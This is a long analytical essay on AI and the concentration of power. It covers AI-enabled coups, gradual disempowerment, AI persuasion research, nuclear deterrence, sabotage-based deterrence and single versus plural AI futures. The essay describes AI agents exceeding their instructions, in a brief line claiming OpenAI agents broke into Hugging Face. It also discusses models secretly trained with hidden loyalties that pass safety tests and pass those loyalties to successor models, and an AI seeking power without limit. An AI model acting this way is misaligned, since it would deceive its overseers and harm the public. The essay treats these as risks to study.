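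In March 1920 right-wing troops occupied Berlin and installed the politician Wolfgang Kapp as chancellor. Senior officials refused to follow his orders, the central bank refused to pay him, and a general strike cut off trains, electricity and water. Kapp had soldiers on his side, but he gave up after four days, mostly because of this civilian resistance. With AI systems to run ministries, payments and power stations, he might have lasted much longer.

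Tom Davidson made a similar point about people inside the state in an interview with Selcuk Gultasli, *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*. A soldier who receives an illegal order has a duty to refuse it, and an official who dislikes a surveillance programme can delay it and question whether it is lawful. An AI system trained for complete obedience would not resist in these ways. People refuse less often than one would hope, and many dictators have found enough willing soldiers, but even a dictator has to keep those soldiers paid and loyal.

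Dean Ball, who leads a policy team at OpenAI, extends the argument to state revenue. In *Introducing Intelligence Age* (2026), he describes the modern state as the result of long bargaining between rulers, owners and ordinary people, in which ordinary people had influence because the state depended on their labour and taxes. A state that collected its revenue from data centres would have less reason to bargain with ordinary people.

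### A coup with very few people

Political scientists often treat a coup as a coordination problem among officers. Each officer wants to end up on the winning side, so the plotters must convince enough of them that the others will join. A plotter whose forces always obey doesn't need to do this. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how advanced AI could let a handful of people, or even one, seize power in an established democracy.

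A head of government or a general could replace staff with AI systems that obey only that leader. This might happen openly, a few offices and military units at a time, because each replacement saves money or strengthens defence. The leader need not be planning a coup at the start. Nor would a coup require automating the whole army, since a few battalions have been enough in past coups when the rest of the army did not intervene.

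Hidden loyalties need more planning. A senior person at an AI company could secretly train its models to serve that person. The models would pass safety tests and work normally for customers, including the armed forces, until that person told them to act. If AI systems did most of the research by then, they might build the same loyalty into their successors, and few people would understand the work well enough to notice.

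The other concern is exclusive access. A few people in a company or government might have the only systems that far outdo humans at hacking, weapons design, strategy and persuasion. They could take over the army's computers, build a robot force of their own, or win office and then dismantle the checks on their power. Davidson told Gultasli that a few hundred or a few thousand people might end up controlling the strongest systems.

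Wider access to superintelligence would help most against plotters who would otherwise have exclusive access to it. If courts, opposition parties, newspapers and rival companies had equally good systems, they could detect the plotters' hacking and prepare for their next move. They would also need enough chips, because a newspaper that rents a hundred copies of a model could not keep up with an owner who runs ten million.

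Public access to superintelligence would do much less against a leader with loyal robot soldiers, because they would follow the leader's orders regardless of which AI assistants citizens had. It would matter more whether anyone else, such as a legislature or a court, could block those orders.

If a model has a hidden loyalty to one person, wider use could even make things worse, since every ministry and company that adopted the model would be running that person's agent. Letting many outsiders inspect the model would help, although a well-hidden loyalty may be very hard to find. Buying systems from several developers would also help, but if one developer had trained its model on another's outputs, the loyalty might have spread to that model too.

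Nobody has attempted a coup like this, so its likelihood is a matter of judgement. In *Extreme power concentration*, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours lists the problem among the world's most pressing, just below a takeover by AI systems acting for themselves. It reasons that some of what would let a misaligned AI seize power would also help people who control an obedient AI to seize it.

### Losing influence without a coup

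People could also lose political power without anyone seizing it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, cultures and states mostly serve people because they need people to function. Voting and consumer choice help, but the authors think that much of the effect comes from this dependence, and that people underrate it because they have never seen a society without it.

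Their economic argument starts from the fact that American consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending and workers receive about 60 per cent of income. Companies make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because they work. If AI did the work and most income went to the owners of compute, companies would increasingly serve those owners and the AI systems that bought things for them. People might still become richer for a while as the economy grew, but they would have less and less say in what it produced.

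The same change would weaken a tax protest by workers. Suppose a government taxes all income at one rate and wages are 60 per cent of income. If every worker refused to pay tax on their wages, the government would lose 60 per cent of its income tax revenue. If wages were 5 per cent of income, it would lose 5 per cent.

Kulveit and colleagues make a more speculative argument about culture. Until now, ideas have needed people to spread them, so an ideology that ruined the communities that believed in it tended to disappear with them. AI systems that write, recommend and repeat ideas to one another could keep such an ideology going. The paper's early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models.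 As a result, a few lines of prompting can now make other companies' models behave like Sydney. The harm was small, but the case shows that a pattern of behaviour can spread between models through training data, although people did most of the spreading.

Kulveit and colleagues base their argument about the state on history. Governments that needed educated workers and willing soldiers built schools and extended the vote. Governments that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to listen to them less. They can also buy the loyalty of the army and the rich. Norway is an exception, but it was a democracy for decades before it found oil. Institutions that are already strong may therefore survive a change in where the government's money comes from, at least while people still run them.

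Kulveit and colleagues argue that even if a healthy government corrected an unhealthy economy, for example by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income, citizens would depend on the government for their living and the government would no longer depend on them. Any company or country that insisted on keeping people in charge would also risk losing to competitors that didn't.

All of this could happen even if every AI system followed its instructions and dozens of developers competed. Wide access might even speed it up, because each business, household and ministry would have its own good reason to hand another task to AI. This is the main difference from the argument about coups, in which the danger comes from a few people having access that others lack.

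Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such accounts describe people heading towards disaster without resisting. Kulveit and colleagues include many feedback loops, he says, but only ones that make the problem worse. People also respond to what they expect, just as a rumour that a bank will fail can cause a run that makes it fail. Workers, voters and churches might mobilise against AI long before it could replace them. Jedlička uses "social singularity" to mean a sudden rupture in society that people cause because they expect a technological singularity.

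There are already small signs of such resistance, such as the American communities Davidson mentions that oppose new data centres. Jedlička's objection makes a smooth slide unlikely, but does not show how the conflict would end. A strike or mass refusal has most force while the government and employers still need the people taking part. If the reaction came ten years too late, the government might police it with machines.

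### One adviser for a billion people

One company might also gain political power by controlling a system that almost everyone uses, without an army and perhaps without ever breaking a law. A billion people would ask its assistant about their taxes, their illnesses and sometimes how to vote. Experiments on AI persuasion give some idea of how much influence the company would have.

In a December 2025 *Nature* study, Hause Lin and colleagues had voters in three countries chat with an AI that argued for a particular candidate. Voters moved towards the candidate they liked less, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. In the United States, a conversation of about six minutes moved support by nearly four points on a 100-point scale, more than video advertisements usually do, and about a third of the shift remained weeks later, according to PsyPost's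 *AI can change political opinions*. The participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the effect in a real campaign might differ, according to Nature Asia.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger test, with nearly 77,000 responses, 19 models and 707 political issues. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and better instructions made it up to 27 per cent more persuasive. Using a larger model or tailoring the arguments to each person had smaller effects. The models persuaded people by giving them a lot of information, and the methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

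These findings partly contradict the idea that whoever has the strongest model will have the most persuasive one. Anyone who can train an open-weight model further can use the most effective method. The owner of a popular assistant has a different advantage, which is that people already talk to the assistant every day.

That advantage matters even more for getting people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) recruited 14,779 British adults and had models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro try to persuade them to sign real petitions, on subjects from nuclear disarmament to animal welfare, in conversations that lasted seven minutes on average. Signing required a name and an email address. Compared with people who had chatted about a neutral topic, those the models tried to persuade were 12.8 percentage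 points more likely to sign in the first study and 19.7 points more likely in the second.

The approaches that changed people's opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. Opinions moved mainly among people who had disagreed with the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported it. A campaign could therefore use an assistant to get its supporters to the polls without changing anyone's mind. The researchers paid people to take part, and they suspect the main difficulty outside the study is getting people to have the conversation at all. Signing a petition is also much easier than joining a strike or risking arrest.

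Even a small persuasive effect can matter if many voters use the same assistant. Suppose 100 million people vote, half of them use one company's assistant, and it persuades one in a hundred of its users to switch from candidate A to candidate B. Those 500,000 switches change the gap between the candidates by a million votes, or one percentage point, because each takes a vote from A and gives one to B. In 2016 Donald Trump won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, the states that decided the presidency, each by less than one point. If two rival companies split those users 60 to 40, and each persuaded one user in a hundred to switch but in opposite directions, the gap would change by only 0.2 points.

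An owner that wanted to do this would probably not announce it. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), researchers didn't tell participants that the assistant would argue from a particular set of values. People's views on spending still shifted towards the chatbot's, although some whose values clashed with it moved the other way. Recognising the bias didn't protect people much, while general knowledge of AI helped a little. A chatbot may also influence people without arguing. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) describes an experiment in which people wrote texts with help from a biased model, and their answers to a later survey moved towards its bias.

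However, a shared assistant need not push everyone towards one opinion. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) cites research in which flattering chatbots endorsed users' views almost 50 per cent more often than other people did, and users trusted and preferred them. A company that only wanted to keep its customers happy might confirm each customer's existing beliefs.

*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) used 7,500 scripted conversations to test AI assistants. The simulated users were identical except for a randomly assigned political identity, and they asked the same questions about abortion, Catalan independence, climate change, Nazism and, as a harmless comparison, pineapple on pizza. The assistants readily agreed with users about pizza and were more restrained about contentious topics. Systems differed in whether they agreed with users, argued or stayed silent. This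 makes a biased assistant harder to expose than a biased newspaper, because everybody can read the same front page, but an investigator has to pose as many different users to find out what an assistant tells each of them.

The effect on a whole society is much less certain. In the simulations in *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026), models that stayed neutral influenced groups least. Models that adapted to each person's profile influenced them most, whether the models agreed or disagreed with that person. Neutral models had more influence in groups of like-minded people, perhaps because they introduced a view that nobody there held. The people were simulated, so the results are hypotheses to test on real people.

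Chatbots can also make politics less hostile. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) had American Democrats and Republicans discuss an issue with a GPT-4.1 chatbot that was given a party identity and a stance. Conversations that defied what people expected of a party reduced polarisation. In a small experiment with 83 people, *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) found that 59 per cent of those who talked to a chatbot that always disagreed changed their opinion, compared with 31 per cent of those who talked to a balanced one. An assistant's owner could use this ability to change opinions to reduce hostility in a country or to win an election.

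### Checks that might hold

The political scientist Adam Przeworski observed that no democracy richer than Argentina was in 1975 had ever collapsed, though some people now dispute this because of Turkey. This record comes entirely from countries whose rulers needed other people, so it offers limited reassurance if that need disappears.

A company that tried to take power would first face its own government, whose police can reach its data centres, bank accounts and staff. *Two Drinks with. . . The Trump Adviser Headed to OpenAI* (Page, 2026) reports that Anthropic received the government's June order at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and complied that day. The state's force is therefore a strong check on companies today, but it does not restrain the person who commands it.

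Courts could rule against such a leader, but judges depend on others to enforce their rulings and may struggle to review decisions that AI systems make. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) points out that the law on delegating power and giving reasons for decisions assumes a human official who can answer for those decisions. It proposes treating the most capable systems as a fourth centre of power, alongside the people, the state and companies, and dividing authority so that each can check the others.

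Because elections come at fixed intervals, a four-year term would contain as much change as forty years do today if events ran ten times as fast. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* applies the same speed-up to the Cuban missile crisis, which would have lasted 31 hours and given President Kennedy 20 minutes to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Davidson's preferred remedy is to give democratic governments AI of their own. Britain and Germany, for instance, might explain their interests to AI negotiators, get a draft arms agreement within a day, and leave the final decision to their leaders. He thinks this is safer than handing power to one trusted person who can act quickly. It would work only if the governments could trust their negotiators not to have hidden loyalties.

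Rival companies are a better check on someone trying to seize power when the leading company is only slightly ahead. If others will have similar systems in three months, a plotter has only that long to succeed, and people who refuse to help can take what they know to a competitor. But three months may be enough if the leading company's research is accelerating.

There is also a serious argument for concentration, which is that a few large owners are easier to hold to account. Inspectors can visit three companies, read their logs and question their chief executives, but nobody can supervise everyone who has downloaded a model. The gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe has no leader whom voters could remove or a court could convict. But large owners can be held to account only if somebody outside them is strong enough to do it. This is difficult because the more capable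 the owners' systems become, the harder it is for an inspector to understand what they are doing. Davidson therefore worries most about rapid improvement in software, because a company could transform its algorithms without any outsider noticing, whereas neighbours can see a new data centre.

### Fear of the companies and fear of the state

The public argument in 2026 has largely been about whom to fear more. Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, fears the companies more. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026), he says he takes the dangers of misuse seriously but thinks a handful of private companies are coming to decide, in the name of safety, who may work at the frontier, what research they may do and how much the public can see. He compares AI to railways, oil and electricity, which whole economies came to depend on.

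Others fear the state, and the June order gave them a strong example. Ball largely belongs to this group, though he criticises both sides. He helped shape the Trump administration's early AI policy. According to Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026), he joined OpenAI to lead Strategic Futures, a new team that works on the company's policy and internal governance. The team regards concentrated power as the most serious long-run risk from AI.

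Ball argues for a balance of power rather than spreading it as widely as possible. He compares a healthy society to a solar system, in which moons orbit planets and planets orbit a sun, and credits the American founders with wanting powers that held one another in place. By his standard, a world has the wrong balance if any malicious person can easily kill thousands, if individuals lack broad access to AI, or if one company or a few companies control the economy. He adds that decentralisation would not deal with AI agents that exceed their instructions, as OpenAI's did when they broke into Hugging Face.

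Ball's principles put individual freedom ahead of some security and economic growth, and make people responsible for how they use AI. He wants collective action only against a small class of serious risks, and as little of it as possible. He thinks an AI system's actions should be traceable to a responsible person or organisation if they could injure bystanders or damage their property, but that people should be free to use AI anonymously in many other settings. Ball admits that these principles conflict. An agent that buys chemicals, for example, may look harmless until somebody asks what they are for, and by then an anonymous user may be impossible to find.

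The principles name no institution that would enforce the limits on OpenAI. Ball, who writes for himself rather than the company, quotes James Madison's warning that "parchment barriers" do not restrain power. Yet in *That Untravell'd World*, a post in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he also expects AI companies to shape or make many of the key governance decisions themselves. Konwinski would probably see the companies' role in those decisions as the problem.

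Companies and governments may not stay separate enough for people to worry about only one of them gaining too much power. If an army ran on one company's models, a hidden loyalty to the company's leader would give that leader power over the state. If the government were that company's largest customer, a president could demand models that obeyed only the president. Buying from several suppliers would make the first abuse harder, but preventing the second would still depend on someone at each company being willing and legally able to refuse.

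## Force and deterrence between states

A country could dominate its rivals by disarming them, without first outgrowing the rest of the world. Amadori and colleagues report that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a lead of a few months in superintelligence could be decisive even against nuclear-armed states. Today, a huge advantage in wealth isn't decisive against such states. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, but the United States can't make Russia give up anything its leaders consider vital, because they could respond with nuclear weapons.

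That threat rests on second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, told 80,000 Hours that an attacker could remove this ability by destroying the weapons before launch, cutting leaders off from their forces, or shooting down the missiles. A better arsenal alone wouldn't be enough. In *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter*, Preble and Ruiz (2026) reject the claim that nuclear superiority lets a state compel a nuclear-armed rival. Winter-Levy similarly thinks confrontations between nuclear-armed states depend mostly on which side is willing to run the greater risk.

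### Disarming a nuclear power

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that the high cost of missile defence has protected deterrence more than physical limits have. In the paper's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the defender spends far more than the attacker. If AI did most of the engineering and management, the interceptor might cost $100,000 while the rival's missile still cost $1 million.

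A hundredfold fall in cost would be hard to achieve through cheaper cognitive work alone. Pimpale cites the accounts of two American rocket companies, which spend 28 to 48 per cent of their money on research and development and 21 to 22 per cent on administration and sales. If AI did all this work for free, total costs would fall only two- or threefold. The rest would have to come from cheaper parts, cheaper factory work and longer production runs. Decoys would also help the side launching missiles. If each missile released nine convincing decoys, the defender would have to shoot at ten objects, and ten $100,000 interceptors cost as much as the missile.

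Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, imagines a missile defence with thousands of interceptors on the ground and about 100,000 in orbit. The United States now has 44 ground-based interceptors, each with about a 55 per cent chance of hitting its target. If misses are independent, six interceptors must be fired at each warhead to bring its chance of getting through below 1 per cent. The 44 would therefore cover seven warheads, while a single submarine can carry as many as 200.

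The attacker would therefore have to find nearly every submarine and truck-mounted missile first. If ten submarines were at sea and the attacker had a 95 per cent chance of destroying each, its chance of destroying all ten would be only about 60 per cent.

Pimpale expects AI to help find submarines by making it cheap to build radar satellites that look for their wakes and underwater drones that follow them. Winter-Levy doubts this because seawater blocks radar, the search area is tens of millions of square miles, and a navy can jam sensors or play recordings of submarines as decoys. Militaries can also hide mobile launchers under netting, which requires no advanced AI. The historical record gives Pimpale some support. According to *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, the United States became much better at tracking submarines and mobile missiles, during and after the Cold War, than most analysts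 realise. Winter-Levy accepts that the United States tracked Soviet submarines well for a time, but says it was never close to being able to destroy the whole Soviet arsenal.

How sure would an attacker have to be? *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for the smallest prize that makes a first strike worthwhile:

V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

If an attack costs 1 and retaliation would do 100 in damage, an attacker with a 50 per cent chance of disarming the enemy completely needs a prize worth 102 for a strike to be worthwhile. The prize need only be worth about 12 when the chance is 90 per cent, and about 2 when it is 99 per cent. Deterrence therefore weakens quickly as the attacker becomes more confident. But nobody can rehearse such a strike against the real targets, and Lalwani doubts that a president would simply believe an AI that claimed to know where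 all of China's weapons were.

Pimpale estimates that an attacker would need two to five years to build what it needed once it had a sufficient AI lead. Chinese developers are now six to seven months behind American ones, so unless the lead grew, the defender would have equally good AI long before the attacker had finished building. Pimpale expects the lead to grow as governments clamp down on leaks and AI speeds up its own development.

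Some defences would also take a long time to build. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that the first of America's new missile submarines, begun in 2020, should be finished in 2031. But a defender can act much faster by sending more submarines to sea and dispersing its launchers. That would undo most of the advantage of a surprise attack in peacetime, the kind Pimpale considers most feasible.

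### Drones, cyberattacks and new weapons

Other proposed routes need less hardware or might work faster, but none clearly removes a rival's nuclear weapons. The times for drones and cyberattacks below are rough guesses.

| Route | Main physical inputs | Time needed | Likely countermeasures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabling nuclear forces | Satellites, underwater drones, accurate missiles, interceptors | 2 to 5 years, according to Pimpale | More launchers, decoys, higher alert |
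| Mass-produced drones | Factories, motors, batteries, explosives, transport | Months to years | Jamming, nets, cheap interceptors, nuclear threats |
| Cyber operations | Computing power and a way into the networks | Days to months | Repairs, isolated networks, backup systems |
| New weapons | Laboratories, test sites, new factories | Unknown; the first atomic bombs took about three years | Copying, new defences, existing nuclear weapons |

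Factory capacity would limit drone production more than money would. At $1,000 each, 100 million drones would cost $100 billion, roughly a ninth of what the United States spends on its armed forces in a year. But a country that made a million drones a year would need between six and seven doublings of output to make 100 million a year, which would take almost seven years if its industry doubled annually and about seven months if it doubled every month.

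Small drones also fly only tens of kilometres, so somebody has to carry them close to the target. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones by lorry to Russian airfields far from the front and damaged several strategic bombers. The loss was serious, but Russia kept its missiles and submarines. A huge swarm might overrun a country without nuclear weapons, but a nuclear-armed country could threaten to retaliate before it lost.

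Cyberattacks need no factories and leave little that satellites can detect, and Anthropic's Mythos has shown how quickly AI can prepare one. But nuclear command systems are much harder targets than ordinary software. The American one has more than 150 systems, some states have command bunkers 700 metres underground, and much of the equipment runs on different software or none. An intruder must stay inside for a long time to be useful, which risks discovery. The intruder also can't test the attack on the real network.

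Even a successful cyberattack might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions in case the government no longer exists, and the Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to launch missiles automatically if an attack killed its leaders. Winter-Levy thinks a cyberattack could give an attacker time to complete a first strike rather than replace one.

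New weapons are the hardest route to judge. Pimpale expects an early superintelligence to start with technologies that people already foresee, much as H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel. Designing a weapon often costs much less than producing it. Over nine tenths of the Manhattan Project's budget went on building factories and making the nuclear material, so a perfect design on the first day would have saved little money. Biological weapons need much less equipment, but they wouldn't stop a submarine crew from firing back, and a disease could spread to the attacker's own people. A superintelligence might also invent something nobody has thought of, which analysis of present-day physics and budgets can't rule out.

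### The American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years and did not take over the world. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* argues that the country could, in theory, have made itself an unchallengeable global government. Americans discussed building up the arsenal and then threatening the Soviet Union with a strike. The mathematician John von Neumann favoured preventive war, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted to use the threat of war to obtain international control. The US government instead proposed the Baruch Plan in 1946, which would have put atomic energy under an international authority, but the Soviet Union rejected it.

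The early American lead in atomic weapons was much weaker than it sounds. The United States had about nine bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 two years later. In 1949 a committee of American officers examined a plan to drop 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities. It expected up to 2.7 million deaths and a loss of 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry, but no surrender. The United States had also sent most of its soldiers home. Its intelligence agencies thought a Soviet bomb was probably still years away, so there seemed to be little urgency.

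The 1950s are a better test of restraint by these standards, because the American arsenal had grown enormously and, in Pimpale's view, the United States could briefly have disarmed the Soviet Union. It still did not attack, partly because the expected deaths appalled President Eisenhower.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom gives several reasons why a group of people with a decisive advantage might not use it. They may value additional power less and less as they acquire it, and so refuse to gamble what they have. They may follow rules or habits instead of calculating how to get the most. They may be confused about their chances, unable to agree among themselves, or unwilling to sacrifice the lives and money it would take.

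An AI might have none of these restraints. If it valued a second galaxy as much as the first, it would accept risks that almost any person would refuse. It could estimate its chances more accurately, and copies of one system with the same goal wouldn't quarrel over who should rule. People who controlled an obedient AI would keep their caution and scruples, but they would have better forecasts and wouldn't need thousands of officers to agree. They might also win with few deaths. Pimpale thinks very accurate, low-yield warheads could cut deaths from a disarming strike from millions to tens of thousands, which would have removed much of Eisenhower's objection.

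Bostrom's argument that an AI would seek power is less certain than his argument about costs. It assumes that the AI pursues some goal without limit, and developers may not train it that way. Lower costs, by contrast, would tempt any owner, human or not.

### Why an expected shift in power can cause war

A state that foresees its own defeat may attack while it still has a chance. Suppose two states share an oilfield that will yield $10 billion a year for ten years. If they fought today, each would have an even chance of winning the whole field, and the war would cost each $10 billion. Fighting is therefore worth $40 billion to each, half of the field's $100 billion less the $10 billion cost of the war. Sharing equally is worth $50 billion to each, so they share.

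Now suppose both states know that in a year one of them will have far better AI and a 90 per cent chance of winning. If the weaker state fought then, it could expect a tenth of the remaining $90 billion, less the $10 billion cost of fighting, which is worse than giving up. The stronger state could therefore take the whole field without fighting. The most it can offer now is the entire first year's output, $10 billion. The weaker state can expect $40 billion from fighting today, so it attacks.

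Both states would prefer to keep sharing, but the stronger one can't prove that it will keep its promise once it no longer needs to. The political scientist Robert Powell showed that this problem can cause war even when neither side is mistaken about the other. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, apply his argument to AI. They note that other governments might be afraid even if a decisive advantage turned out to be impossible, because their fear depends on whether they believe it is possible.

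In the example, war becomes less likely if it costs more or if the weaker state doubts that the shift will happen. If war cost the weaker state more than $40 billion, as a nuclear war surely would, waiting would be better. If the weaker state thought the shift had only a one-in-four chance of happening, it could expect waiting to bring up to $10 billion this year plus a three-in-four chance of a $45 billion half-share later, worth about $44 billion in total.

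Patell and Guest therefore think the United States could lower the risk of war by making other countries more confident that it would never threaten their survival. It might promise this publicly, restrict how its agencies use powerful AI, or write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the instructions that govern its models. They admit that a penalty for breaking the promise may look large today but trivial once AI has made the country far richer, and that a new president may want different things. So they also discuss guarantees that would make an attack physically difficult, although many of these need technology that doesn't exist.

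In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that a country that joins the race risks losing it, provoking a preventive war, and losing control of the AI itself. They consider loss of control the worst danger, because it could threaten everyone's survival, including the winner's.

War could start even without a planned attack. Governments can't count AI ability the way they count missiles, so two rivals might both believe they would win. A secret cyberattack could leave one side unaware that its forces no longer worked. Fear of a disarming strike might persuade a weaker state to let AI make launch decisions. Taiwan makes many of the world's most advanced chips, so a race to build superintelligence could also worsen the existing dispute between China and the United States over the island.

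Rendall and colleagues are unsure that preventive war would follow. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until late, and it is hard to imagine a nuclear power bombing another's data centres over research that looks harmless. They think an attack would become much more likely if a rival's AI were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion. Leaders' disbelief therefore makes war less likely for now, but it also delays any agreement that might prevent it.

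### Threatening to sabotage a bid for dominance

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose turning the temptation to strike early into a stable standoff, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Under MAIM, any state that makes an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence can expect its rivals to sabotage the project.

Rivals might respond to a state's superintelligence project in escalating steps, first spying on it, then secretly corrupting a training run, then openly attacking data centres through their networks, and finally bombing them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that such a standoff may arise by default, since governments would fear both that a rival might succeed and that it might cause an accident. The threat of attack alone might be enough to persuade states to avoid provocative projects.

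Nuclear deterrence works because a state that waits keeps its weapons and stays safe. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* assumes that the winner of an AI race would dominate everyone else completely, so a state that waits could not retaliate afterwards. Before the race is won, sabotage would give the state that is behind an alternative to racing harder or starting a war.

Hendrycks and colleagues' main red line is what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AIs do all the research that produces the next AI. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, object that nothing in AI development is as unmistakable as a nuclear launch. If AI did 70 per cent of a laboratory's research in spring and 80 per cent by autumn, no single step would obviously justify an attack.

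The evidence from Anthropic strengthens this objection. Even with inside access, METR couldn't say precisely how much the company's progress had sped up. Foreign spies would have to reach a more definite answer without the company's help. If a recursion took a year, an investigation as long as METR's eleven weeks would take about a fifth of that time.

A state could also hide its project, perhaps underground or by spreading the work over many sites. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the largest data centres are hard to bury because they cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat. That is convincing about the buildings, but satellite images can't show whether the chips inside are being used to serve customers or to design the next model. Governments are also slow to act on what they learn. According to *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*,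 foreign inspections of the Soviet Union's illegal biological weapons programme did not begin until two years after a defector revealed it.

Escalation is the most serious difficulty. The 2018 American nuclear policy allowed a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A Chinese leader considering sabotage of an American project would have to weigh the chance of American dominance later against the chance of nuclear war now, and might decide not to act. Wildeford and Delaney add that sabotage might not work for long, since the victim can rebuild its data centres or move the training elsewhere.

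Hendrycks and Khoja answer that critics wrongly judge the proposal as nuclear retaliation. They compare it instead to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, which don't wait for an attack. They also think that vague red lines can work. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has tested the limit by shutting down its power grid. But a vague line on AI research would be much easier to cross by accident, because companies do that research every day, whereas shutting down a power grid is plainly hostile.

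The threat of sabotage might also fail to deter a determined rival. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, point out that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having it sabotaged, so it might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still slow the race, because the racing state would have to spend heavily on protection. They add that if it refused all talks and inspections, its rivals would know what it intended. They also expect a recursion to take months or years, which would leave time to respond.

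This last assumption matters more than the disputes over wording. MAIM works best when progress is neither gradual nor a matter of weeks. Gradual progress gives rivals time to watch, complain and negotiate, but less reason to attack. If progress takes only weeks, they have a strong reason to attack but almost no time.

American policy may move in the opposite direction. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) identifies the lack of a strategy for deterring theft or sabotage of American AI as a significant gap, and recommends committing to responses such as sanctions. Wanting to protect companies from theft is reasonable, but the more credibly a country threatens to punish sabotage, the less it has to fear that others will interrupt its own bid for dominance.

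### American and Chinese positions in autumn 2026

American leaders describe AI as a race they mean to win. In September 2026 President Trump declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", said that the United States was ahead of China and would stay there, and played down calls for a slowdown, according to Rendall and colleagues. His administration says it is pursuing global dominance in AI and has promised to remove regulations that stand in the way. It has also allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which is hard to reconcile with its belief that the winner takes everything.

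The Chinese government doesn't talk this way in public, and Rendall and colleagues conclude that it doesn't yet appear to be racing for superintelligence. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who attributes claims of a Chinese race for lasting dominance almost entirely to "US-associated actors", many of them in the technology industry. They also see less secrecy and fewer technology controls than in the nuclear arms race. But the American order in June barring foreigners from two models was a step towards such controls, and Alibaba has openly made superintelligence its goal.

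China's public position is weak evidence of its plans, because a government with a secret project would have good reason to sound uninterested. Rendall and colleagues worry more that American talk of a race will start one. They want the United States to share whatever it learns about keeping AI under control, even if China offers nothing in return, because no country gains if a rival loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons for much the same reason.

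## Whether one system or many is safer

Having fewer superintelligences would seem safer if a single badly controlled one could endanger everybody, but a world with only one has nothing to fall back on if it fails or its owner turns cruel. Naam's *two ai futures to choose from* contrasts a "Singleton" future, where safety comes from one AI that trustworthy people designed extremely well, with a "Plural" future, where it comes from billions of people having capable AIs of their own. Which is safer depends on who might misuse the systems, whether they would all fail in the same way, whether they could police one another, and how competition would affect them.

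### Misuse by one person among many

Suppose n people have unrestricted access to a superintelligence, and each has a probability p of using it for mass destruction in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p at one in a million, the result depends almost entirely on the number of people:

| People with access | Chance of at least one attack in a year |
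|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001% |
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 1 million | 63% |
| 10 million | 99.995% |

Using the same probability of misuse, p, for everyone understates the risk from small groups. People who fight their way to sole control of a superintelligence are not a random sample of humanity, and nobody could punish them afterwards. A ruler with a 1 per cent chance of misusing the system each year adds as much risk as about 10,000 ordinary users who each have a one-in-a-million chance. Over 50 years, the chance that the ruler misuses it at least once is almost 40 per cent.

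The economist Kaushik Basu, in *Is an AI-pocalypse inevitable?*, points out that the only country to use atomic bombs in war did so while it had a monopoly, and that restraint took hold after others acquired them. This is a single case from a world war already under way, and the United States did not use the bomb again while its monopoly lasted. The case also supports having several holders more than it supports having millions.

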